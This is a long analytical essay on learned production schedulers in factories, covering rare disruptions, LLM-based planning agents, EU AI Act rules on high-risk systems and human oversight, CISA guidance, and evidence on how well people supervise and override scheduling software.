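Changing a due date can eliminate tardiness that no reordering can. In the two-machine example, the best order after the four-hour breakdown leaves job A nine hours late and the other two jobs on time. If A's customer agrees to wait until hour 16, the same timetable has no tardiness.

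A typical dispatching policy cannot choose any of these options. The one Tassel and colleagues trained can only rank the lots that a free machine could process now. Its input includes 13 features for each lot, such as priority, waiting time and the time left until the deadline, but none indicates whether the customer would accept a later delivery.

Part of this gap comes from how engineers divide up the problem. In the model of production control that Mayerhoff and Schmidt use, overtime and changes in processing speed belong to capacity control, and sequencing works within the limits that capacity decisions set. Engineers could also give a policy control of overtime, with a penalty in the reward for each extra hour. Due dates and subcontracting are harder to include because the simulator would need a realistic model of how another company responds.

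### Knowledge that is not in the data

Planners may also know things that no database contains. The complaint that scheduling theory neglects such knowledge long predates learned schedulers. McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott (1988), in *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*, argued from a preliminary field study that the theory of the time did not represent real job shops and applied only to situations that are fundamentally static and behave like the models.

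Modern simulators address some of this criticism by including random breakdowns and a steady flow of new jobs. They account less well for what a planner learns in conversation. Suppose a production lot must enter a furnace within six hours after a one-hour cleaning, and the furnace has just failed. Repairs take four hours on average. A policy that uses this average will start the cleaning now, because the expected wait afterwards is only three hours. A planner who has heard from the technician that the spare part arrives tomorrow will delay the cleaning and save the lot.

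If the technician had a field for entering the expected repair time, the policy would have that estimate and could use it more consistently than a busy planner. But someone has to think of each field in advance and keep it up to date, and staff are likely to neglect a field that matters once a year. Informal knowledge can also be wrong. A planner may remember that a customer never minds a late delivery but not know that the customer has since cut its stocks. The second premise is therefore strongest for recent, specific information about the event and weaker for a planner's general sense of how the plant works.

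### General-purpose agents

AI agents built on large language models challenge this premise more seriously than wider training does. An agent can read a supplier's email, look up a contract, compare the cost of overtime with the penalty for a late delivery and draft a message to the customer, even if nobody has simulated the outage. It could also ask the technician when the part will arrive.

Some factories have begun to use agents for related work. NVIDIA (2026) describes a reference design for a "factory manager" agent that connects to a plant's existing data and tools and coordinates more specialised agents. One example is Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, which makes more than a thousand products a year. When a rush order arrives, agents run simulations to balance costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups, so a planner does not have to query each system by hand.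 NVIDIA says the system can cut costs by up to 20%, which is a vendor's estimate of potential savings, not a measured average.

This is much closer to a planner's work than ranking lots is. But a factory with so many products changes over often, so rush orders there are probably routine. In NVIDIA's more detailed example, agents reinspect a faulty circuit board, send a robot to take it for repair, and write a report on the likely cause with a recommended correction. In both examples, agents investigate a problem and prepare a response, which is different from managing a week-long outage alone. In November 2026, NVIDIA was offering the design through early access. Developers can define which decisions need an operator's review.

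A plant could test agents on rare events that have already happened. For example, it could give an agent the records, emails and prices available on the first day of a past outage, then ask experienced planners to compare the agent's proposals with what the plant did. Nobody could be sure how the alternatives would have turned out, but the planners would notice if the agent had overlooked an option or proposed one that did not exist. This test is easier to run than a comparable test of a dispatching policy because it does not require a simulator that can produce the event.

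If agents do well in such tests, the remaining limit is mostly what they are authorised to decide. A company could let an agent approve overtime up to a fixed sum, as it might with a junior planner, and require a manager's consent above that. CISA warns that language models can fabricate information and "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial control. Approving a Saturday shift or proposing a later delivery date is usually a commercial decision, so the warning is a reason to separate commercial decisions from safety decisions, not to keep agents out of planning.

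### Too many decisions to approve

In a fab that makes 1,500 dispatching decisions a day, checking each one for 30 seconds would take 12.5 hours, nearly all of it spent on routine decisions. This is a convincing objection to having people approve every one.

It is less convincing for whole plans, but there too approval can involve less checking than one might expect. At Lenovo's factory in Hefei, spending even five seconds on each of the 6,000 or more orders in a plan would take over eight hours, but the entire scheduling process takes 30 minutes. If planners release the plan, as they appear to, they can check only a summary and a small share of the orders. That may be enough to notice a missing order from an important customer, but not hundreds of orders that are each slightly out of place.

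Supervision avoids the problem of volume because people handle only exceptions. Whether they can act in time depends on the event. A stopped bottleneck machine is obvious, and a week-long outage leaves time to arrange overtime. A power cut is just as obvious but leaves much less time. A frozen production database might go unnoticed until someone finds that a lot is not where the screen shows it. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The third premise is therefore most plausible for long, visible outages, provided that operators stay attentive and keep their skills up.

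### Answering for the result

A customer with a late order will want an explanation from a person. This is a good reason to make someone responsible for the policy, but it doesn't follow that anyone must approve its decisions. Plant managers are already responsible for thousands of decisions made each week using fixed dispatching rules, without approving each one.

Approval can even make responsibility less clear. If a planner accepts 1,500 proposals a day and one of them ruins a valuable lot, the planner will be on record as having agreed to it, despite having had no real chance to assess it. A more useful arrangement would make one person answerable for the policy's goals and limits, give another the authority to stop it at any hour, and record the information available to the policy at each decision. CISA similarly recommends that companies define everyone's role in advance, partly to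 avoid confusion about liability after an incident, and log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of other machines and users.

Approval makes more sense for decisions that are large, infrequent and hard to reverse, such as cancelling an order or shutting down a line. A person has time to consider these, and the delay does little harm compared with a mistake. Most dispatching decisions have none of these features.

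### Would people stay anyway?

The rival explanation is that people remain because of integration, trust and the way factories are organised, whatever the scheduling method. Mayerhoff and Schmidt's description of planning and control supports this. It covers eight tasks: lot sizing, throughput scheduling, resource planning, plan approval, checking availability, order release, capacity control and sequencing. A dispatching policy takes over only sequencing. Even if it handled every rare event perfectly, people would still have to do the other seven tasks or automate them separately.

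Rare events may not be the main reason plants require human approval. If they were, plants would probably relax it more readily with conventional methods, which do not depend on training examples, yet Seagate rolled out a conventional scheduler gradually. Operators there apparently wanted to see any new scheduler work on their own line before they trusted it.

Micron, by contrast, stopped requiring human approval. Good results on ordinary days seem to have been enough for this decision, since the two-week evaluation it reported probably included few rare events. However, the policy only adjusted an existing rule, and the settings could return to the engineers' defaults, so Micron was not relying on the policy alone in a rare event.

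On this evidence, integration and organisation better explain why people are present, while rare events help to explain why plants limit what a policy can do without them. An operator may distrust a scheduler because nobody knows how it will behave in a long outage, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. A record of overrides would help if it gave the reason for each one. If operators mostly intervened to correct missing data or a customer's priority, better integration would remove much of the need for them, whereas if they mostly intervened during severe disruptions, the argument from rare events would be much stronger.

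### When a scheduler is high-risk under EU law

The law could also require operators to stay in the loop. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act of 2024. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the Act's binding rules with the guidelines and recommendations that most other regulators have issued. The Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, and a production scheduler could enter that class in two main ways.

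One is as a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws. An ordinary scheduler is unlikely to qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation that are unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. According to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that optimises the order of a lift's stops, for example, would not be a safety component. Choosing which lot goes onto a machine is a similar task, as long as separate safety controls prevent a bad choice from hurting anyone.

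The other way concerns workers. Point 4(b) of Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended to "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". According to *Recital 57* on the same site, this is because such systems can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights at work.

| What the scheduler does | Likely classification |
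|---|---|
| Chooses which lot runs on which machine, without data about workers | Not high-risk |
| Checks only that a worker is certified for the machine | Less clear, but probably not high-risk |
| Gives each job to the worker with the best record on similar jobs | Probably high-risk |
| Assigns shifts according to punctuality and performance ratings | High-risk |

The last row follows an example from the European Commission, in which a shift scheduler gives the most important shifts to the best-rated workers, which affects their pay. The Commission places a courier company's parcel-tracking system outside this category because it helps staff correct errors and monitors staff only incidentally. A system that tracks lots through a fab would probably fall outside it for the same reason, unless managers also used it to evaluate operators.

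Some learned schedulers would be close to the boundary. *Learning to Schedule Machines and Operators* (Taji, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop with 20 machines and 12 operators. The learned policy chooses the product, and a fixed formula then picks the machine and the operator. The formula gives its largest weight, 30%, to a score based on each operator's expected speed, which rises with practice and falls after a long break. The score is partly meant to share work fairly instead of always relying on the best employees.

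The operators in that study are artificial, so it has no legal consequences for anyone. A real plant would have to calibrate the model, and Taji and colleagues suggest using cycle-time records from the shop floor. If these records covered individual workers, the system would allocate tasks according to their past performance, which probably makes it high-risk under the Act even if the aim is fairness. The plant seems unlikely to avoid that classification by arguing that the formula, not the learned policy, chooses the worker, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose.

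The Act exempts some limited tasks, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the exemptions do not apply if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their performance at work. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that human intervention does not by itself take a system out of scope, so a plant cannot avoid the classification just by keeping a planner in the loop.

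These readings rely partly on guidance that could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* dates the draft to 19 May 2026, before the July amendment, and reports no formal timetable for adopting it.

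### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and stop it safely. The oversight measures should suit the system's risks, context of use and degree of autonomy.

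The Act does not generally require a person to approve every decision. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. A high-risk scheduler could therefore comply with a person on the loop, if that person had the information, training and authority to intervene. A stop button alone would not be enough if the operator could not tell that something was wrong.

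These duties do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include allocating tasks to workers. For safety components and other regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A plant may retrain its scheduler many times a year, and if retraining a policy counts as such a change, the system could have to comply after all.

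The European Union has moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The change matters mainly to manufacturers that build AI into a machine's safety functions, and much less to plants that use software to decide which job a machine runs next.

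Companies that provide or use AI systems, including ordinary schedulers, must already take measures to help their staff understand AI, although the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. EU law does not currently require anyone to approve the decisions of a typical dispatching policy.

### Guidance on industrial control

The guidance from CISA and its partners goes further than the law on human approval, but it is voluntary. It covers operational technology, meaning systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It advises owners and operators of critical infrastructure to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and possible delays in the AI's response.

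How far the guidance applies to a scheduler depends on what the scheduler controls. The guidance places manufacturing execution systems, which track lots and machines, at the level of site-wide supervision, where its examples of AI are predicting maintenance and making recommendations to operators. These examples cover a policy that proposes a plan, but not one in direct control. The guidance is also mainly concerned with physical harm rather than late orders. A chemical plant where the wrong sequence could bring incompatible materials together therefore has much more reason to follow the advice strictly than a plant that assembles laptops.

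For systems that only make recommendations, CISA suggests that companies use their normal process for approving changes. For systems that change control logic themselves, it recommends points at which a person must step in, triggered by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. It also advises plants to set thresholds for returning to methods without AI, and to keep the ability to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. This is close to the fallback design that engineers already use, in which people take over only when the automatic methods fail.

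That last resort is only useful if people still know how to run the plant. A planner who has not built a schedule by hand for two years may have the authority to take over in an outage, but will probably do it slowly and badly. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when it fails, and lists keeping those skills in practice as a benefit of human involvement. This is a reason to leave some routine decisions to operators, even when the policy would decide slightly better.

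## How well people supervise a scheduler

A planner who supervises a scheduler has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether the scheduler is at fault, choose a better action, and later hand control back. A planner can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Skill at arranging overtime, for example, is little help if nobody has noticed that the production database froze three hours ago.

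A planner can't easily tell from a list of late orders how much of the tardiness was the scheduler's fault. In the two-machine example, a policy that still runs job A first after the four-hour breakdown causes 12 hours of tardiness, while the best possible order causes 9. The list shows all 12 hours but not which three were avoidable.

Mayerhoff and Schmidt found no learned scheduler that had run a live production line autonomously for a sustained period, so there is hardly any direct evidence on how well people supervise one. The best indirect evidence comes from process plants, warehouses, purchasing departments and shops, and from fabs that use conventional optimisation.

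### The ironies of automation

The classic argument against relying on supervision comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, and these tend to include the hardest cases. But operators learn to handle hard cases by running the plant every day, and automation takes that practice away.

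Bainbridge divides the operator's knowledge into two kinds. One is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it only by acting and seeing whether the action worked. The other is a mental picture of what the plant is doing now, including predictions and half-made decisions. This picture takes time to build, and operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build it. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system does not have it.

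Experiments on vigilance have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Checking the computer's decisions is also difficult for operators, because the company installed it to decide better than they do. Bainbridge concludes that a person can judge only at a general level whether the decisions seem acceptable. In one study that Bainbridge cites, performance was worse with a computer aid because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

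### A planner who steps in twice a year

Suppose a planner who used to rebuild the schedule on each of 220 working days a year now steps in only twice a year. The planner would need 110 years to get as much practice as one year used to provide. If four planners share the duty, each handles a real case once every two years on average. Feedback is also slow, because the backlog from a week-long outage can take months to clear. The planner may not learn how well the first intervention worked until shortly before the second.

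People supervising a scheduler often have more time to think than the operators in Bainbridge's examples. Half an hour spent working out the state of the plant is 0.3% of a week-long outage, but a twelfth of a six-hour waiting-time limit. Bainbridge considers people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. In a long outage, therefore, slow reactions matter less than forgetting how the plant works or which suppliers can take on extra jobs.

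Later evidence from factories is indirect, but some of it supports the worry about skills. *Deploying an Advanced A.I. Diffusion Scheduler at a Renesas Fab* (Adamson, Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) lists as an advantage that new operators can start work without extensive knowledge of the fab. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. The Renesas scheduler makes it easier to hire from those later generations, who would also have to take over if it failed.

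Other evidence suggests that people may need to take over less often. Steele, Elaoud and colleagues (2024) report in *Deployment of a Novel Production Planning and Prescriptive Analytics Solution* that an optimisation-based planning system at Seagate's fab in Northern Ireland can react by itself when many lots are scrapped and machines go offline, and that it kept other machines from running out of work. These are preliminary results from the vendor and its customer, with no figures for such events. If they hold up, Seagate's planners will handle fewer crises and so get less practice for those that remain.

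Automation can also improve people's thinking in a crisis. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots planned less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because the autopilot freed them from steering. Similarly, a fallback rule that keeps choosing the next lot could free a planner to spend the first hours of an outage calling suppliers. None of this evidence measures how quickly a planner's skills fade, which a plant would need to know to decide how much practice is enough.

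### Workers who choose a different box

The largest experiment on how workers depart from an algorithm's instructions took place in warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm prescribes which box packers should use and the order in which they should pack the items. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. In a talk, *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, Imdahl (2023) reported that about three quarters of the changes were to a larger box and that switching increased packing time by 50%.

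Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly, for example because the items fit in the box only in one awkward arrangement.

The team then built an algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. If each switch adds 50% to packing time, the fall in switching would reduce average packing time by only about 2.5%. The rest of the reduction may have come from roomier boxes being easier to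 pack.

The experiment randomised which version of the algorithm was used, and workers could deviate from either. It therefore shows that a company can save time by anticipating deviations, but not how much a typical deviation helps or hurts.

The rates should not be applied to factories. A packer can see at once that an item doesn't fit, and a bad choice affects one box, whereas a planner who moves a job forward delays others, and the effects may take weeks to appear. The distinction between the two kinds of deviation is more likely to apply. An operator who knows that a spare part arrives tomorrow has information the scheduler lacks, while skipping a set-up because it is tedious is a deviation of the second kind. Factories could also copy the remedy. If operators regularly refuse a sequence, engineers can add the reason to the scheduler as a constraint or a penalty.

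### What planners add to purchase orders

Purchasing is closer to a planner's work. In *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025) used four years of data from a large maker of materials handling equipment, where planners review the purchase orders that a decision-support system recommends. They trained models to predict which recommendations a planner would improve. The company could then automate the others.

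In the setting studied, this approach automates about 84% of recommendations and keeps three times more of the planners' improvements than automating the same share at random, which would keep about 16%. If "three times more" means three times as many, the approach keeps about 48%. The company would then save most of the reviewing time but lose around half of the planners' improvements.

Human review improves few orders, even where it is most useful. In the earlier draft that Imdahl presented, the method automated more than 70% of orders. Planners adjusted 5.9% of the rest, and 47% of those adjustments were improvements. For every 1,000 orders reviewed, planners therefore made 59 adjustments, of which about 28 helped and 31 did not.

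Whether such a yield justifies the work depends on what is at stake. Imdahl weighs the value of an improvement, *p*, against the average cost when the planner does not improve the order, *s*, and the cost of the planner's time, *c*. If *q* is the probability of an improvement, a review is worthwhile when

$$qp - (1-q)s - c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{s+c}{p+s}$$

Suppose an improvement is worth €1,000 and the two costs are €5 each. A review then pays off if the chance of an improvement is above 1%. If an improvement during an outage is worth €20,000, the chance only needs to be above 0.05%. This is a good reason to leave routine decisions to the scheduler and send decisions about a long outage to a person.

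The hard part is estimating *q*. A model that learns from past corrections has the same shortage of examples as the scheduling policy, so it may give a low score to the orders that an unprecedented event has made unsuitable. A plant can add a simple rule that sends every decision about a failed bottleneck machine to a planner, whatever the model predicts. Imdahl and colleagues also point out that automation leaves the model fewer planners' decisions to learn from, and their threshold allows for this. Automation also gives planners less practice, which the formula above does not include.

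### Private information, delay and error

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at a large retailer, where managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when past data were limited or uncertainty was high. Overrides did harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. The first result is encouraging for rare events, which by definition have little past data. But a severe outage also brings calls from angry customers and sales staff, so the conditions that make overrides useful can occur at the same time as those that make them harmful.

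Some overrides mainly change the timing. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field study, found that store managers kept postponing orders when the system recommended one and rushed to order when it did not. In a factory, a planner might similarly wait another shift to see whether a queue shrinks. Waiting can be sensible when new information is coming, such as a technician's estimate of the repair time, but otherwise it only adds delay.

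People may also override a scheduler for reasons that its objective does not include. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and interviewed staff. Bakers used what they could see and sense on the spot to deliberately overrule the forecasts, and they also overruled them for reasons of craft that had little to do with economic efficiency. These reasons do not prove that the overrides improved the forecasts, but they suggest that it would be a mistake to treat every override as a bias.

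It can be hard to find out whether managers are right to override software, as Amazon's recent difficulties show. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* retells a 2026 Business Insider report that warehouse managers repeatedly overrode software for assigning staff. Managers complained that the software moved workers away from areas that urgently needed them and ignored differences between employees. A Chinese account of the same report, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), adds that some managers asked engineers to turn the automation off and that, according to an internal Amazon document, the company could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. Amazon replied that it was testing the software in only a few US warehouses, that managers still made the final decisions, and that the problems were not widespread.

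As Amazon's document points out, if managers override whenever they expect a recommendation to fail, the company mostly records outcomes for the recommendations they liked. A company can fix this without enforcing every decision. In a field experiment on prices for 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked some of the changes that people proposed and let others through. To limit the business risk, they blocked only changes that an algorithm predicted would do relatively badly. A factory could likewise block some small overrides, such as swapping two jobs that both have plenty of time, and leave people free to intervene in anything serious.

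### Trust in conventional schedulers

Operators distrust some schedulers that were not trained on data. *Deployment of an Advanced A.I. Scheduler at Photolithography* (Moss, Xenos and O'Donnell, 2022) describes a scheduler at the Seagate fab that combines mathematical optimisation with simpler search methods. It sends a new schedule to the dispatching system every five minutes, and had run around the clock for more than a year when the paper was written. Two of the three writers work for the vendor, Flexciton, and the third works for Seagate.

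The scheduler has to plan for wafers and for reticles, the fragile, expensive plates that carry the circuit pattern. Every move risks damaging a reticle. On one group of machines, throughput rose by 9.4%, queue time fell by 4.3%, and staff moved reticles 5.3% less often. These figures compare several months before and after the change, so other improvements at the fab could have contributed.

The team introduced the scheduler over several rounds of trials, in which they checked data, adapted the model and agreed with the people affected on how to weight different goals. A visual interface helped explain decisions that seemed counter-intuitive. Acceptance was particularly important on the machines that produced these results, because operators there fetch the reticles from cabinets by hand, and a schedule they ignored would have had little effect. Moss and colleagues report positive feedback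 from operators, but give no figures on how often operators departed from the schedule or whether the interface changed this.

Adamson and colleagues concluded from live trials at the Renesas fab in Florida that operators' feedback can speed up acceptance of the scheduler. They also mention low adherence as a weakness of advanced scheduling elsewhere. The average batch size grew by 36% at the cleaning machines and 13% at the furnaces, but lots took slightly longer, which Renesas accepted as part of its goal. An operator who didn't know about that goal could reasonably have thought the scheduler was making lots wait for no reason.

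Surprising decisions, wrong data and disagreements about goals are therefore problems for any scheduler that looks further ahead than the person at the machine, including a learned policy. A learned policy's goals and limits are also only partly written down, so when it makes a strange decision, engineers may not be able to tell whether it has found a clever solution or is extrapolating from unfamiliar inputs.

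### Three ways to explain a decision

In *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions for smart production*, Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) questioned all 11 members of a planning team responsible for the German sites of a multinational manufacturer. The planners wanted AI recommendations to be explained, including the assumptions behind a plan and the alternatives the program had evaluated. The team already corrects a simple planning program by hand every day and will soon get a better one. Five of the planners expected such systems to threaten their own jobs in the medium term, but all 11 thought AI would help protect their sites against competition or relocation.

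One common method is feature importance, which divides a score among the inputs that produced it. SHAP, a widely used version, measures how much the score changes when the program adds an input, averaged over every order in which it could add them. Suppose a lot's score is 1.0 if the program knows nothing specific about it, 1.6 if it knows only the due date, 1.2 if it knows only the set-up time, and 2.2 if it knows both. The contribution of the due date is

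$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1.6-1.0)+(2.2-1.2)\right] = 0.8$$

and that of the set-up time is 0.4. Together they explain the whole difference between 1.0 and 2.2. A planner can see from this that urgency mattered most. But the explanation would look just as reasonable if the due date were wrong or the database had frozen, because it describes how the policy used its inputs and cannot confirm that they are true.

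A second method compares the policy's decision with a rule that staff already know. After the four-hour breakdown, the screen could show that the earliest-due-date rule puts job A first, while the policy puts job B first because A can no longer finish on time. Staff can then focus on the decisions where the policy departs from normal practice. But if the two disagree on 5% of 1,500 decisions a day, staff still have 75 to review, and the familiar rule may itself be a poor guide during an outage.

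The third method simulates the alternative. In the same example, it would show that running B first saves three hours of total tardiness but delivers A five hours later. A planner can weigh these effects and may run A first despite the higher total tardiness if the delay would force A's customer to stop a production line. The comparison is only as accurate as the simulator.

Heider and colleagues add that planners can quickly verify an explanation based on a hard constraint, such as a missing part, but find explanations based on preferences or trade-offs much harder to assess.

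### Do explanations improve judgement?

Explanations can make people accept more decisions without helping them tell good ones from bad. According to Heider and colleagues, larger studies of how explanations change people's behaviour were mostly done in fields far from production. They cite one on social-media monitoring, in which the usefulness of explanations depended on the classifier's accuracy. In their own study, they asked planners what they wanted but did not test whether explanations led to better plans.

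In a hypothetical case, adding explanations raises the share of good proposals that planners accept from 70% to 90%, and the share of bad ones from 30% to 50%.

| | Correct judgements without explanations | Correct judgements with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 90% of proposals are good | 70% | 86% |
| Rare event, 20% of proposals are good | 70% | 58% |

The explanations increased planners' trust by the same amount in both cases. This improves results on normal days, when most proposals deserve to be accepted, but makes supervision worse in rare events. A company that tested the explanations only on normal days would conclude that they work. A useful test would therefore show planners a mix of good and deliberately bad proposals, with and without explanations, and record how often they accept each kind.

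### Measuring supervision

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread, because a rate of zero could mean that the scheduler is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Plants also need to record the reason for each override and its outcome, and compare that outcome with a simulation of the rejected decision. For rare events, there will be too few cases to judge whether overrides help. A planner who makes two overrides a year will have made only 20 after ten years. If ten of them helped, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

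Workload limits how carefully people can check. If the monitor raises 15 false alarms a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate, people spend two and a half hours a day on false alarms. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Plants should therefore compare overrides in busy and quiet periods, since planners may be intervening most when they have the least time to think.

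Engineers learn more from response times if they measure each step separately. Suppose staff take three hours to notice a frozen database, ten minutes to identify it as the cause, and another ten to switch to a manual list. Training planners to decide faster would save a few minutes, while an automatic check on the age of the data could save almost three hours. It also helps to measure how long control takes to return to the scheduler, because a planner may give one customer priority during an outage and forget to remove it afterwards. An expiry date on every override would remove it automatically.

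Regular practice is the most direct answer to Bainbridge's argument. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. For scheduling, a planner could build the schedule by hand on one working day in twenty, which gives 11 days of practice a year. If the scheduler normally cuts tardiness by 4%, this would lower the average reduction to about 3.8%.

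Planners don't learn to handle a power cut on ordinary days, so plants also need drills on a simulator. A planner who sees two severe events a year would handle six with four drills added. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but Bainbridge notes that the trainer can choose an unlikely event that the trainee doesn't know about. Bainbridge also notes that training should teach general strategies more than specific responses. In some drills, the alarm should fail. Each drill should continue until the planner has handed control back. Engineers can then run the tuned dispatching rules from the same starting point to see whether the planner did better.
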